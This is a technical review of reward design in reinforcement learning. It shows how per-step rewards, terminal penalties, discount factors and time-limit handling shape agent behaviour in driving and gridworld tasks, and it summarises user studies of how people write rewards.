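Jena and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question, in imitation learning. In the method they studied, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward is a function of D. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive.

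As a control, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5. The agent then received the same reward at every step whatever it did, either +0.69 or −0.69, and nothing for finishing. They ran this on five grid tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test episodes for each.

| Task | What ends the episode, apart from the time limit | Success at +0.69 per step | Success at −0.69 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
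| Empty | the goal | 0% | 100% |
| DoorKey | the goal, behind a locked door | 0% | 25% |
| GoToDoor | any of four doors, of which only the red one counts | 0% | 38% |
| RedBlueDoors | the blue door, which counts only after the red one | 0% | 0% |
| DistShift | the goal or lava | 0% | 65% |

With the positive constant, the agent never completed any task. A real discriminator hardly helped as long as the reward could not be negative. Success was 3% in the Empty task and 0% in the others, and episodes always ran to the time limit.

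With the negative constant, the agent learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. In the Empty task, it could end an episode early only by reaching the goal, so it succeeded every time without any information about what the goal was. In tasks with other ways to end early, it often took those. In DistShift, a failed episode must have ended in lava or run out of time. If the agent takes the nearest door, the four-door result should be near 25%. Jena and colleagues report 25% in their text and 38% in their table, but 60 test episodes from three runs are too few for the difference to mean much.

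Once the discriminator was trained, the negative reward did much better, with 83 to 93% success in the three tasks with more than one kind of exit. A reward that could take either sign reached 91 to 97%. So a useful signal can largely overcome the constant, but only if it is strong enough.

A constant can even look like a good reward if it suits the task. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, a constant positive reward and no demonstrations. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task is mostly to avoid falling over. But when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the non-negative reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

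*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found that per-step costs led a simulated pendulum to end its episode early, and suggests positive rewards as a good default in tasks with early termination. This advice seems to contradict Jena and colleagues, but it is sound for balancing a pendulum, where the episode ends only in failure. When a car is driving to a destination, the episode also ends in success, so the same default would reward the car for delaying its arrival.

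### What do the remedies cost?

**A larger terminal penalty** is the obvious fix. At the roundabout, any collision penalty above 50 makes waiting until the time limit better than crashing at once, and with the training discount, 40 is enough for a wait of any length. However, the designer has to raise the penalty for every bad exit. If the penalty for leaving the lane is still 1, that remains the least penalized way to end the per-step penalties. The threshold of 50 also accounts only for the time penalty. For the parked car to score higher than one that crashes halfway, the collision penalty must exceed 661.5, because the crashing car collects speed reward on the way.

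The drawback is that an agent that often fails may stop trying. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports this for a walking robot on the hardest terrain, where it has to cross stepping stones or balance beams. A policy trained from scratch often stops short of the obstacle instead of risking a fall. The researchers added a bonus for moving forward at close to the commanded speed. This bonus is another per-step term, so a designer who adds one has to compare it with the fall penalty again.

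**Removing the time penalty** makes c zero, so no wait, however long, can outweigh the crash penalty. This would make little difference to the incentive to drive faster at the roundabout. Without discounting, the speed reward adds up to 1,250 over the 125 metres at any speed up to 5 metres per second, because a slower car gets less reward per step but drives for more steps. Only the time penalty then favours a faster drive, taking 25 from a drive at 5 metres per second and 50 from one at half that speed. But discounting favours the faster drive even without the penalty, because the reward comes sooner.

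In other tasks, removing the penalty still leaves the agent with a reason to delay. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a legged robot at the end of the episode for reaching its target and penalises effort during it, most heavily while the robot walks. Discounting gives later penalties less weight, so the robot gains by walking as late as possible. The researchers therefore added a penalty for stalling.

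**Penalizing the remaining time** keeps the time penalty but removes the incentive to escape it. A car that crashes after t of its 500 steps would receive a penalty of 10 plus 0.1 for each of the 500 − t steps it avoided. Its total penalty is then always 60, compared with 50 for waiting, so crashing is worse by exactly the crash penalty of 10. Kostrikov and colleagues do something similar for learned rewards by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. In Jena and colleagues' tests, this worked poorly when there were several exits. It had 26% success in the four-door task, apparently because it did not distinguish good exits from bad ones. A designer who writes the reward by hand can make that distinction, but has to find all the exits.

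Knox and Stone (2014) turned simple episodic tasks into continuing ones, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward. This reduced the problems caused by mostly positive human reward and in some cases solved them. When an interruption doesn't end the underlying task, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* recommends stopping the episode but still counting the estimated value of the next state. This is correct when a human presses a stop button, but not when a car crashes, because there is no further driving to count.

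**A hard constraint** rules out an action regardless of its effect on total reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) adds a shield that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions. In a toy task, a car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of the experiment despite the penalty for crashing.

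The shield in that task only had to detect which walls were within 60 pixels of the car. At a roundabout it would have to predict what other drivers will do, and a shield that is too cautious would leave the car stuck at the entrance. Other methods build the constraint into the learning algorithm and adjust the penalty's weight during training until the agent satisfies the constraint. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, notes that a weighted sum cannot guarantee that a constraint holds in every situation, but it adds that these adjustable penalties often make training unstable.

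## How do the discount factor, time step and horizon change a term's weight?

The discount factor changes the balance between two terms whenever they pay at different times. A one-time penalty P that lies n steps ahead counts now as

γⁿP

A per-step term w that starts now can total at most w/(1 − γ), the same limit as for the total penalty of an endless wait. This is 10w at γ = 0.9 and 100w at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ shrinks both this total and the discounted value of a penalty far in the future, but it shrinks the distant penalty by a much larger factor.

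### A collision three seconds ahead

CIRL has the lowest discount factor of the audited rewards. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, trained their car at ten steps per second with γ at 0.9. The car earns its speed in km/h at every step, which the audit put at 60, and loses 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. A collision three seconds ahead is 30 steps away, so it counts as

−100 × 0.9³⁰ = −4.2

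With γ at 0.99 it would count as −74.

The car also loses its future speed reward, which is worth at most 600 at the moment of impact when γ is 0.9 and at most 6,000 when γ is 0.99.

The figure of 60 per step is too high, however, because the formula that Liang and colleagues print caps the speed reward at 25 per step when the car follows a lane and at 35 when it goes straight through an intersection. On a turn, the reward peaks at 20 and falls at higher speeds. The cap doesn't change the audit's undiscounted return if the car keeps to 25 km/h, because it then earns 25 for 720 steps instead of 60 for 300, and both total 18,000. With discounting, the return also depends on how quickly the car earns the reward, so the table gives both versions. All amounts are losses, valued at three seconds before the crash.

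| Part of the collision's cost | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Written penalty of 100 | 4.2 | 74 |
| Lost future reward at 60 per step | up to 25 | up to 4,438 |
| Lost future reward at 25 per step | up to 11 | up to 1,849 |

Raising γ increases the written penalty's absolute weight but reduces its share of the total return lost to a crash. At 25 per step, the penalty is at least 29% of that loss when γ is 0.9, but may be only 4% when γ is 0.99. Doubling the penalty at the higher γ might therefore increase the total loss by only 4%.

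At γ = 0.9, discounting makes the penalty for a crash three seconds away tiny. A car that slows from 25 to 10 km/h for a single step loses 15 points, about as much as it would lose from a crash that was certain to happen three seconds later.

Discounting this heavy can make crashing the better choice. Suppose a car earns 60 per step at 60 km/h, and an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead. If the car drives on, it collects 15 more steps of reward and then crashes. If it brakes firmly, it stops just in time after 30 steps, waits five seconds and then drives on at full speed. At γ = 0.9, crashing returns 456 and braking returns 428. At γ = 0.99, braking is far better, returning 3,531 compared with 754 for crashing.

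This reversal does not occur at the lower speeds that the cap encourages, because a short horizon does less harm when the car needs little time to react. At 25 km/h, the same brakes stop the car in about 1.25 seconds, and even at γ = 0.9 braking returns 119, compared with 64 for crashing.

Liang and colleagues also trained a version without the off-road and collision terms. It succeeded 31% of the time, instead of 71%, on a task with one turn in a town it had not trained in. The penalties evidently affected learning despite the low γ, but the experiment removed both together, and their discounted totals can differ greatly. The car loses 100 at every step in which it overlaps the sidewalk or the opposite lane, which can add up to a discounted total of 1,000 at γ = 0.9. The collision term has the same written weight but applies only once.

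### What does a discount factor of 0.99 mean in seconds?

A discount factor's effect in real time depends on how often the agent applies it. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps. Those 69 steps last a little over two seconds in the racing game and more than two minutes in the lane-change task by Huegle and colleagues. The table uses the discount factors and step lengths that Knox and colleagues collected for their ten papers, including the 0.033-second step they assumed for Min and colleagues.

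| Reward | γ | Time between discounts | Half-life | What is left of a reward 10 s away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 0.66 s | 0.003% |
| Racing game; Min and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 2.3 s | 5% |
| CARLA; Toromanoff and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 6.9 s | 37% |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 13.8 s | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 27.6 s | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.99 | 1 s on average | 69 s | 90% |
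| Huegle and colleagues | 0.99 | 2 s | 138 s | 95% |
| LeTS-Drive | 1 | 0.1 s | none | 100% |

Eight of the ten papers use a discount factor of 0.99, yet their half-lives differ by a factor of 60. Knox recommends that anyone who sets a discount factor calculate a similar quantity, the time it takes a reward to fall to 10% of its value. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this time is about 2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and 4 minutes at 0.999.

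To keep the same discounting in real time when the step changes from Δt to Δt′, the designer needs

γ′ = γ^(Δt′/Δt)

This follows from requiring the same total discount after any time T, since the old agent takes T/Δt steps in that time and the new one takes T/Δt′. For example, a γ of 0.99 at steps of 0.4 seconds corresponds to 0.9975 at steps of 0.1 seconds. CIRL's 0.9 at 0.1 seconds corresponds to 0.656 at 0.4 seconds, which is lower than most people would choose.

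The weights of per-step terms also need converting. If the step becomes half as long, the car receives a time penalty twice as often, so the penalty has to be about half as large. The weight of a one-time term such as a collision stays the same. A designer who converts γ but leaves the reward function unchanged doubles the effect of every per-step term relative to the collision penalty.

**Skipped frames** make the step length easy to misread. A simulator often runs faster than the agent needs to make decisions, so it repeats each chosen action for several frames and gives the agent the sum of those frames' rewards. The roundabout agent, for example, discounts once per decision, or every four frames.

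This difference determines whether the penalty for a crash can ever be smaller than the penalty for waiting there. The time penalty is 0.1 per frame, and the collision penalty is 10. Because γ = 0.99 applies only once per decision, the discounted penalty for an endless wait is 40, so a long enough wait is penalized more than a crash. A reader who took the step length from the simulator and γ from the paper would apply γ at every frame, get 0.1/0.01 = 10 for an endless wait, and wrongly conclude that any finite wait is penalized less than a crash.

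Discounting can also go wrong when actions differ in length. Some of the intersection agent's actions last two, four or eight steps. The audit gives the agent's γ as 0.99 but does not record whether the training code applied it once per action or once per step. If it was applied once per action, the bonus for a crossing that ends 40 steps from now would keep 67% of its value over 40 single-step actions, but 95% over five eight-step ones. The agent would then have an incentive to choose long actions even when short ones suited the traffic better. Applying γᵏ to an action that lasts k steps removes this incentive.

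### When a time limit looks like the end

Training code usually stops an episode after a fixed time even if the task could go on. One reason, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, is that an agent might otherwise wander in circles forever. If the code treats running out of time like a crash, it leaves out future reward that the agent could still have collected.

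The mistake enters through the way most agents learn. Instead of waiting for a complete return, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the average return from each state s, and after a step to a new state s′ it moves its estimate for s towards the target

r + γV(s′)

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. No reward follows a true ending, so the target there is r alone. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, writes the second part of the target as γ(1 − c) times the best next value, where c is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore learns the return up to the first collision, so the effective penalty for a crash includes the lost future reward.

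Liang and colleagues write their target without any such switch, as r + γQ′ for every step, where Q′ is the estimated value of what comes next. Taken literally, this would count the value of future driving even after a crash had ended the episode, leaving only the written penalty to discourage crashes. They probably simplified the formula in the paper. They also say that episodes end on collision, on arrival or when time runs out, but they don't say how the code treated time-outs.

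Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed what happens when the code treats a time-out as a true ending and the agent cannot observe how much time is left. The same state is sometimes followed by more steps and sometimes by the end of the episode, so the agent's estimate of its value settles between the two cases. In their simplest example, an agent stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps, and each step appears to it to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode.

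A parked car is nearly such an agent. At the roundabout it has 125 decisions before time runs out, so its apparent chance of ending is 1/125 per decision. This acts as a second discount, and the combined factor is

0.99 × (1 − 1/125) = 0.982

Each decision costs 0.4, so the agent would value endless parking at −0.4/(1 − 0.982), or about −22, instead of −40. The bug would nearly halve the effective weight of the time penalty and leave the collision penalty unchanged. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the audited agents handled time-outs correctly, but rarely had the information to check. LeTS-Drive instead discarded any run that hit its time limit. Knox and colleagues note that this makes the value estimates somewhat optimistic. The agent also never learns from a run in which the car simply stood still.

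How to treat a deadline depends on whether it is part of the task. When it is, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input. In a 300-step version of the Hopper task, their one-legged robot learned to leap forward just before time ran out, because falling after the deadline did not reduce its return. An agent without this input, trained with γ = 1, sometimes stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright.

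If the deadline exists only for training, the agent should still bootstrap from the last state. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Standard training did much worse over long runs, even with episodes of 1,000 steps.

Current software makes the distinction explicit. Older versions of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, reported a single "done" flag for every kind of ending. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, programmers frequently used that flag to decide whether to bootstrap, which gives the wrong target after a time-out. Since version 0.26 there are two flags, termination for an ending that belongs to the task and truncation for a stop imposed from outside. The correct target is

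r + γ(1 − terminated) V(s′)

Newer tools follow the same convention. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a collection of environments that restart automatically, keeps the last observation of each episode so that the agent can bootstrap from it. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training on GPUs, sets the successor value to zero after termination and to a supplied estimate after truncation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a template for a network-control task that treats an empty battery as a termination and reaching the maximum number of steps as a truncation.

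Having two flags does not guarantee correct use. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive*, a guide to automatic restarts, mentions the option of not bootstrapping after truncation and accepting the error. The designer also has to classify each ending correctly as termination or truncation. *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. If the roundabout code treated leaving the lane as truncation, the car would keep credit for its expected future driving and lose only the written penalty of 1.

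A method that calculates returns from recorded runs, without bootstrapping, needs another remedy. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) lets such runs continue past the nominal limit until the missing tail is negligible. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, then k extra steps leave a tail of at most

r_max · γᵏ / (1 − γ)

Discounting reduces a term's weight to 1% of its original value after 44 extra steps at γ = 0.9, but after 459 at γ = 0.99. For a car with ten steps per second, that is 4.4 or 46 more seconds of driving.

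### Does γ belong to the task or to the learning method?

Knox and colleagues set γ to 1 in their audit because they regard discounting in these papers as an aid to learning, not as part of the task. They say an episodic task should have no discounting. Knox has since distinguished the problem-side discount factor, which defines the return by which people should judge a policy, from the algorithmic discount factor, which is a setting of the learning method. Lowering the algorithmic factor makes training more stable but moves the agent's objective further from the real one. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox has seen, this factor is usually 0.99 or lower.

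Knox recommends leaving every episodic task undiscounted because people do not judge outcomes with exponential discounting and a discounted return is hard to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step, trips of 200 and 400 steps have undiscounted returns of −200 and −400, which are the negatives of their lengths. At γ = 0.99 the returns are −87 and −98, so a trip that takes twice as long looks only 13% worse.

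An agent's behaviour depends on the discount factor it trains with, whether that factor is considered part of the task or part of the learning algorithm. Knox gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops. One gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better when γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5.

A driving example from Pardo and colleagues shows the same effect on risk. A car sits nine places from an exit in a slow queue. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of moving up one place at each step. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so a crash costs the car exactly the discounted bonus it would otherwise have collected. Pardo and colleagues used the task to study deadlines,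 but it is easy to solve without one. Assuming that the car otherwise keeps its place, staying multiplies the value of the next place by 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ), and overtaking multiplies it by 0.8γ/(1 − 0.1γ). The two are equal at

γ = 6/7 ≈ 0.857

The best policy never overtakes if the discount factor is above this value, and overtakes at every opportunity if it is below. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the discount factor alone determines how much collision risk the car should accept to save time.

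For this reason, it is worth checking whether the audit's verdicts survive discounting. At the roundabout, the car makes 31 full decisions before the crash, each worth 4 × 4.9 = 19.6. It then earns 4.9 for one more frame and loses 11 for the collision and for leaving the lane:

19.6 × (1 − 0.99³¹) / (1 − 0.99) + (4.9 − 11) × 0.99³¹ ≈ 520

The parked car's return is about −29, so crashing still scores higher. The next table shows the same calculation for all nine rewards, using each paper's γ and the audit's other assumptions.

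| Reward | Crash halfway, discounted | Parked, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive (γ = 1) | −2,342 | −120 |
| Isele and colleagues | −9.1 | −0.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 520 | −29 |
| CARLA | 161 | 0 |
| CIRL | 600, or 250 with the cap | 0 |
| Min and colleagues | 100 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 158 | −991 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 100 | 15 |
| Jaritz and colleagues (racing game) | 7,288 | 0 |

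The order stays the same in all nine. Wang and colleagues' reward still depends on a parked car's desired speed. If that speed is zero, parking returns about 631, again more than crashing.

Leaving out the discount made most of the failing rewards look better than they are. The car collects its speed or progress reward from the start, but the collision comes at the end, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than the reward. At the roundabout, the collision penalty needed to make parking the better choice rises from 661.5 to about 760. For CIRL at 60 per step, it rises from 17,000 to about 3 × 10¹⁶, because half a minute of discounting at 0.9 reduces any penalty to almost nothing. These figures apply only to the decision to set out. The discounted penalty grows back towards its written size as the car approaches an obstacle, so an agent with a low γ can still learn to brake.

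Discounting shifts the intersection reward slightly the other way. Driving scores higher than parking once the car succeeds in more than 87% of its attempts, compared with 83.5% without discounting. The parked car receives most of its time penalty late, so discounting reduces the penalty for waiting.

Yin, Wen and Liu (2024), in *Analyzing And Bridging The Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward And Discounted Reward*, treat the total return as the ideal objective and the discounted return as the practical one. Their analysis shows that raising γ towards 1 may not close the gap between the two in environments with cycles. A higher γ can also disrupt training. When Pardo and colleagues set γ to 1 on standard robot tasks, agents that could not see the remaining time often diverged. Letting them see it helped most at this setting, so part of the instability came from how time limits were handled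 and not from the long horizon.

Even if people care less about later outcomes, that would justify including some discounting in the task, but not a fixed γ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has established fixed discounting as a suitable model of human preferences in general, and derives a more general form from seven axioms of rational choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites extensive behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, the proportion of value lost with each further second of delay falls as the delay grows, and no single γ can reproduce that. A preference for sooner rewards would also hardly explain CIRL's discount factor, under which a collision ten seconds away has almost no weight.

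Some designers use γ to change which behaviour is best, which makes it part of the task even if they don't say so. Knox and Stone endorse short-sighted learning for tasks that have a goal and mostly positive human reward, because such reward causes loops at high discount factors. A low γ suppresses the loops but doesn't correct the reward, so raising γ later to make the agent plan further ahead would bring them back.

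*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the discount do the work of a penalty. When the agent violates a safety constraint, the method multiplies γ at that step by

α = exp(−λ Σᵢ cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the size of each violation and λ sets the severity. A violation with α = 0.5 halves the value of everything that follows, so it costs 1,250 when the agent expects 2,500 and 125 when it expects 250. The designer does not have to match a fixed penalty to the size of the other terms. The sign of the future still matters, though. For a car that expects to lose 40 by waiting at a blocked roundabout, halving the future would be worth 20 points, and the violation would become a reward.

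## How do people get "A matters more than B" wrong?

Published reward functions rarely show how their designers chose the numbers. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning set the reward values for a small simulated task. The participants had an hour to set only four values and were asked to think aloud. Sixteen of them submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least some versions of the task.

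### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the routes between them. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to eat as much as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and a meal stops its hunger for only one step. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step, and only drinking at the water removes it.

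A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. The task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. It does not include thirst, which matters only because it prevents eating.

Each participant wrote a reward by giving a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. At every step, the agent receives the value for its current combination, so all four values are per-step terms. The table shows the task metric written as a reward, and the rewards of two participants whom Booth and colleagues call P23 and P25. "Fed" means not hungry.

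| State | Symbol | Task metric | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed and thirsty | c | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | d | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Participants could have used the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], as the reward function, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of them added shaping, usually by assigning a value to not being thirsty.

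The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and 1 postdoctoral scholar from four US research universities. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but passing one in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify. Besides the reward, each participant chose the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor γ. They could train agents, watch them and revise the reward, and they tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

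### How value iteration tests a reward

An agent that behaves badly may have a bad reward, or it may simply have learned badly. Booth and colleagues separated the two with value iteration, a method that calculates the best policy from the known rules of the grid. It starts with a guess at the value V of every state and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a, and E averages over the chance of becoming thirsty. Each pass carries information about later rewards one step further back. Booth and colleagues stopped when the estimates changed by less than 0.01, and read off the action with the highest value in each state.

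They did this once with the participant's reward and γ, and once with the task metric and a γ of 0.99. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the average number of fed steps. If the two averages were the same, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water. A reward encodes the task if it is valid for all 12 placements.

| Grid | Participants | Valid at the shortest distance | Valid at the longest distance |
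|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 (5 steps apart) | 4 (16 steps apart) |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 (3 steps apart) | 10 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 30 | 25, or 83% | 14, or 47% |

The test is strict, because even a policy that eats slightly less than the best one fails. It also uses the participant's γ, so some failures could come from a short horizon rather than from the four reward values. But P23's reward shows that the values alone can cause a failure.

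### When staying at the water pays more

P23's reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are as far apart as possible, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat, which leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty.

A rough estimate shows why. Suppose the food is n steps from the water. An agent that has just drunk stays free of thirst for 10 steps on average, and it reaches the food before thirst returns with probability

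q = 0.9ⁿ

On average it spends 10(1 − q) of those 10 steps walking towards the food and the other 10q eating. Once thirsty, it walks back as far as it came, which takes another 10(1 − q) steps. Its average reward per step over the whole trip is therefore

[10(1 − q)·b + 10q·d + 10(1 − q)·a] / [10 + 10(1 − q)]

At three steps, q is 0.729, and P23's values give

(2.71 × 0.5 + 7.29 × 1.0 − 2.71 × 0.05) / 12.71 = 0.67

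When the food is nine steps away, q is 0.387. The agent spends more time walking and less time eating, and its average reward falls to 0.41 per step. Staying at the water gives 0.5 per step, or about 0.45 if the agent is thirsty for one step in eleven before it drinks again. Over 200 steps, an agent that fetches this food collects about 82, while one that never eats collects between 90 and 100.

P23 gave the agent 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty and 0.5 for merely not being thirsty, which is the right order. But the agent gets 0.5 on almost every step it spends at the water, and when the food is far away it gets 1.0 on only about a quarter of steps. The driving rewards have the same error, because the reward for progress accumulates over the route but the crash penalty does not.

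The estimate also shows how large the value for not being thirsty can be. If staying at the water pays b per step, fetching food is better when (1 − q)a + qd > b, which can be rearranged as

(b − a) / (d − a) < 0.9ⁿ

The left side is the gain from no longer being thirsty, as a share of the gain from being neither thirsty nor hungry. The right side is the chance of reaching the food in time. The next table applies this to five rewards, including the best-performing reward that Singh and colleagues found for a version of the task without a time limit and the reward submitted by participant P28.

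| Reward [a, b, c, d] | Left-hand side | Longest walk for which fetching food is better |
|---|---|---|
| Task metric [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | any |
| Singh and colleagues [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | 0.07 | 24 steps |
| P28 [−1.0, −0.05, −0.25, 1.0] | 0.48 | 7 steps |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.52 | 6 steps |
| P25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.65 | 4 steps |

These distances are approximate because the estimate ignores discounting, the time spent drinking and the value of c. The estimate does explain why distance affected the participants' results so much. At the longest distance, the share must be below 0.39 on the small grid and below 0.19 on the large one. Singh and colleagues' reward also encourages drinking, but its bonus for a hungry agent is only 0.04, compared with 0.55 in P23's.

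P23 had described this danger during the session. P23 said that a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, and added that a negative value for being both hungry and thirsty makes this worse. This matches the formula, where lowering a raises the left-hand side. P23's reward nevertheless has both features. Booth and colleagues do not report the order of events, so P23 may have noticed the problem too late, or noticed it in an earlier reward and misjudged how small the value had to be.

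### A success with a negative value

P25 gave being fed and thirsty a reward of −0.35, and P28 gave it −0.25. Both are sign errors, because the task metric counts every step in that state as a success. P25's explanation was that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry. This reverses the stated goal, which concerns only hunger.

In this task, however, the minus sign does no harm by itself. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so adding a constant to all four values leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding 1 to P25's reward gives [0, 1.3, 0.65, 2.0], which has no negative values and the same best policy. The remaining mistake is the order of the values, because a hungry agent that isn't thirsty still earns more than a thirsty agent that isn't hungry.

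Even that order has little effect on the return. An agent that becomes thirsty while eating can't eat again until it has drunk, so it spends at most one step per trip both fed and thirsty. A nine-step trip under P25's reward averages about −0.03 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying at the water. Raising the −0.35 to 1 would close only about a tenth of this gap. Most of the gap comes from the +0.3 for a hungry agent that isn't thirsty and the −1 it receives on every step of the walk back.

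Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under P25's reward is to drink forever, but they don't say which placements this applies to. By the estimate, it applies when the food is more than about four steps away.

### Ranking states instead of adding up their rewards

Booth and colleagues took detailed notes of what participants said, summarised each statement, and grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and then 10 broad ones. In one recurring theme, participants ranked the states by how good they were and assigned numbers to match. P28, for example, gave the worst state −1 and the best state 1, put being hungry but not thirsty at −0.25 because it is "not particularly as bad", and chose "some arbitrary small value" for the remaining state.

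83% of participants said something of this kind, but only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they didn't pay enough attention to accumulation.

A ranking shows which of two states is better to be in, but not how many steps in one should make up for a step in the other. The designer sets that ratio through the sizes of the rewards, so participants who chose the sizes to express how good each state felt were setting the ratio without meaning to.

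The explanation is plausible, and the arithmetic of P23's and P25's rewards supports it, but the figures do not prove that ranking states caused the errors. Twenty-five participants ranked states and only 16 submitted an invalid reward, so at least nine people ranked states and still wrote a valid reward. P23 mentioned accumulation and still wrote an invalid one. The most direct test would compare the share of invalid rewards among people who mentioned accumulation with the share among those who did not, but Booth and colleagues do not report these separately. People also leave a lot unsaid when they think aloud, so more than the 30% who mentioned accumulation may have had it in mind.

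Some participants reasoned about it correctly. P5 realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty (*a* in the formula) was too large, because the agent would expect to incur it on the way back to the water. P27 wanted a very large reward scaling factor because the agent might see little food. Scaling the whole reward may help the agent learn, but it can't make food more attractive than waiting at the water.

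The study's incentives may have encouraged invalid rewards. Participants received $40, and the ten whose agents performed best received a $10 bonus. The researchers measured performance cumulatively, so a reward that made the agent learn quickly could do well even if it ranked the wrong policy first in the hardest placements. A participant could have knowingly accepted that risk, although the quoted transcripts suggest that participants were more often confused than making a deliberate trade-off. Booth and colleagues also found that many participants fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm, which is a separate problem from invalid rewards.

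One gridworld and one hour are a narrow basis for conclusions about professional practice. Practicing designers have more time, but they also have more terms to weigh and usually can't calculate the best policy. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. When asked how they wrote the first version, with several answers allowed, 15 said they used intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 said they started from someone else's reward, and only ten said they started by specifying a performance objective. This suggests that designers don't usually work backwards from the task metric.

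### Can people without AI training write rewards?

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked whether people without AI expertise find it easier to state a goal than to write a reward. They recruited 15 participants online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Each participant watched videos of three tasks and tried to specify an objective that would produce the behaviour shown. In one task a robot moved a suitcase, in another it stacked blocks, and in the third a battery-powered car picked up a passenger and had to recharge.

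Participants stated a goal by selecting the facts that should be true at the end, such as where the suitcase is. They wrote a reward by filling in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For instance, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so the table had between 24 and 35 scores, though most could stay at zero. Rani and colleagues checked the rewards with value iteration, as in the Hungry Thirsty study, and counted a reward as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video.

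Of the 45 rewards, 21 were correct (47%), compared with 8 of the 45 goals (18%), although goals were expected to be easier. The usual mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true for only part of the video. The robot holds the suitcase on the way but has put it down by the end, so a goal that requires both holding and delivering it is impossible to achieve. A score for holding the suitcase is less of a problem in a reward, because it can be one of several scores the robot collects on the way.

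Two follow-ups removed the difference.

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15, three tasks each | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 5, three tasks each | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15, one task each | 67% | 67% |

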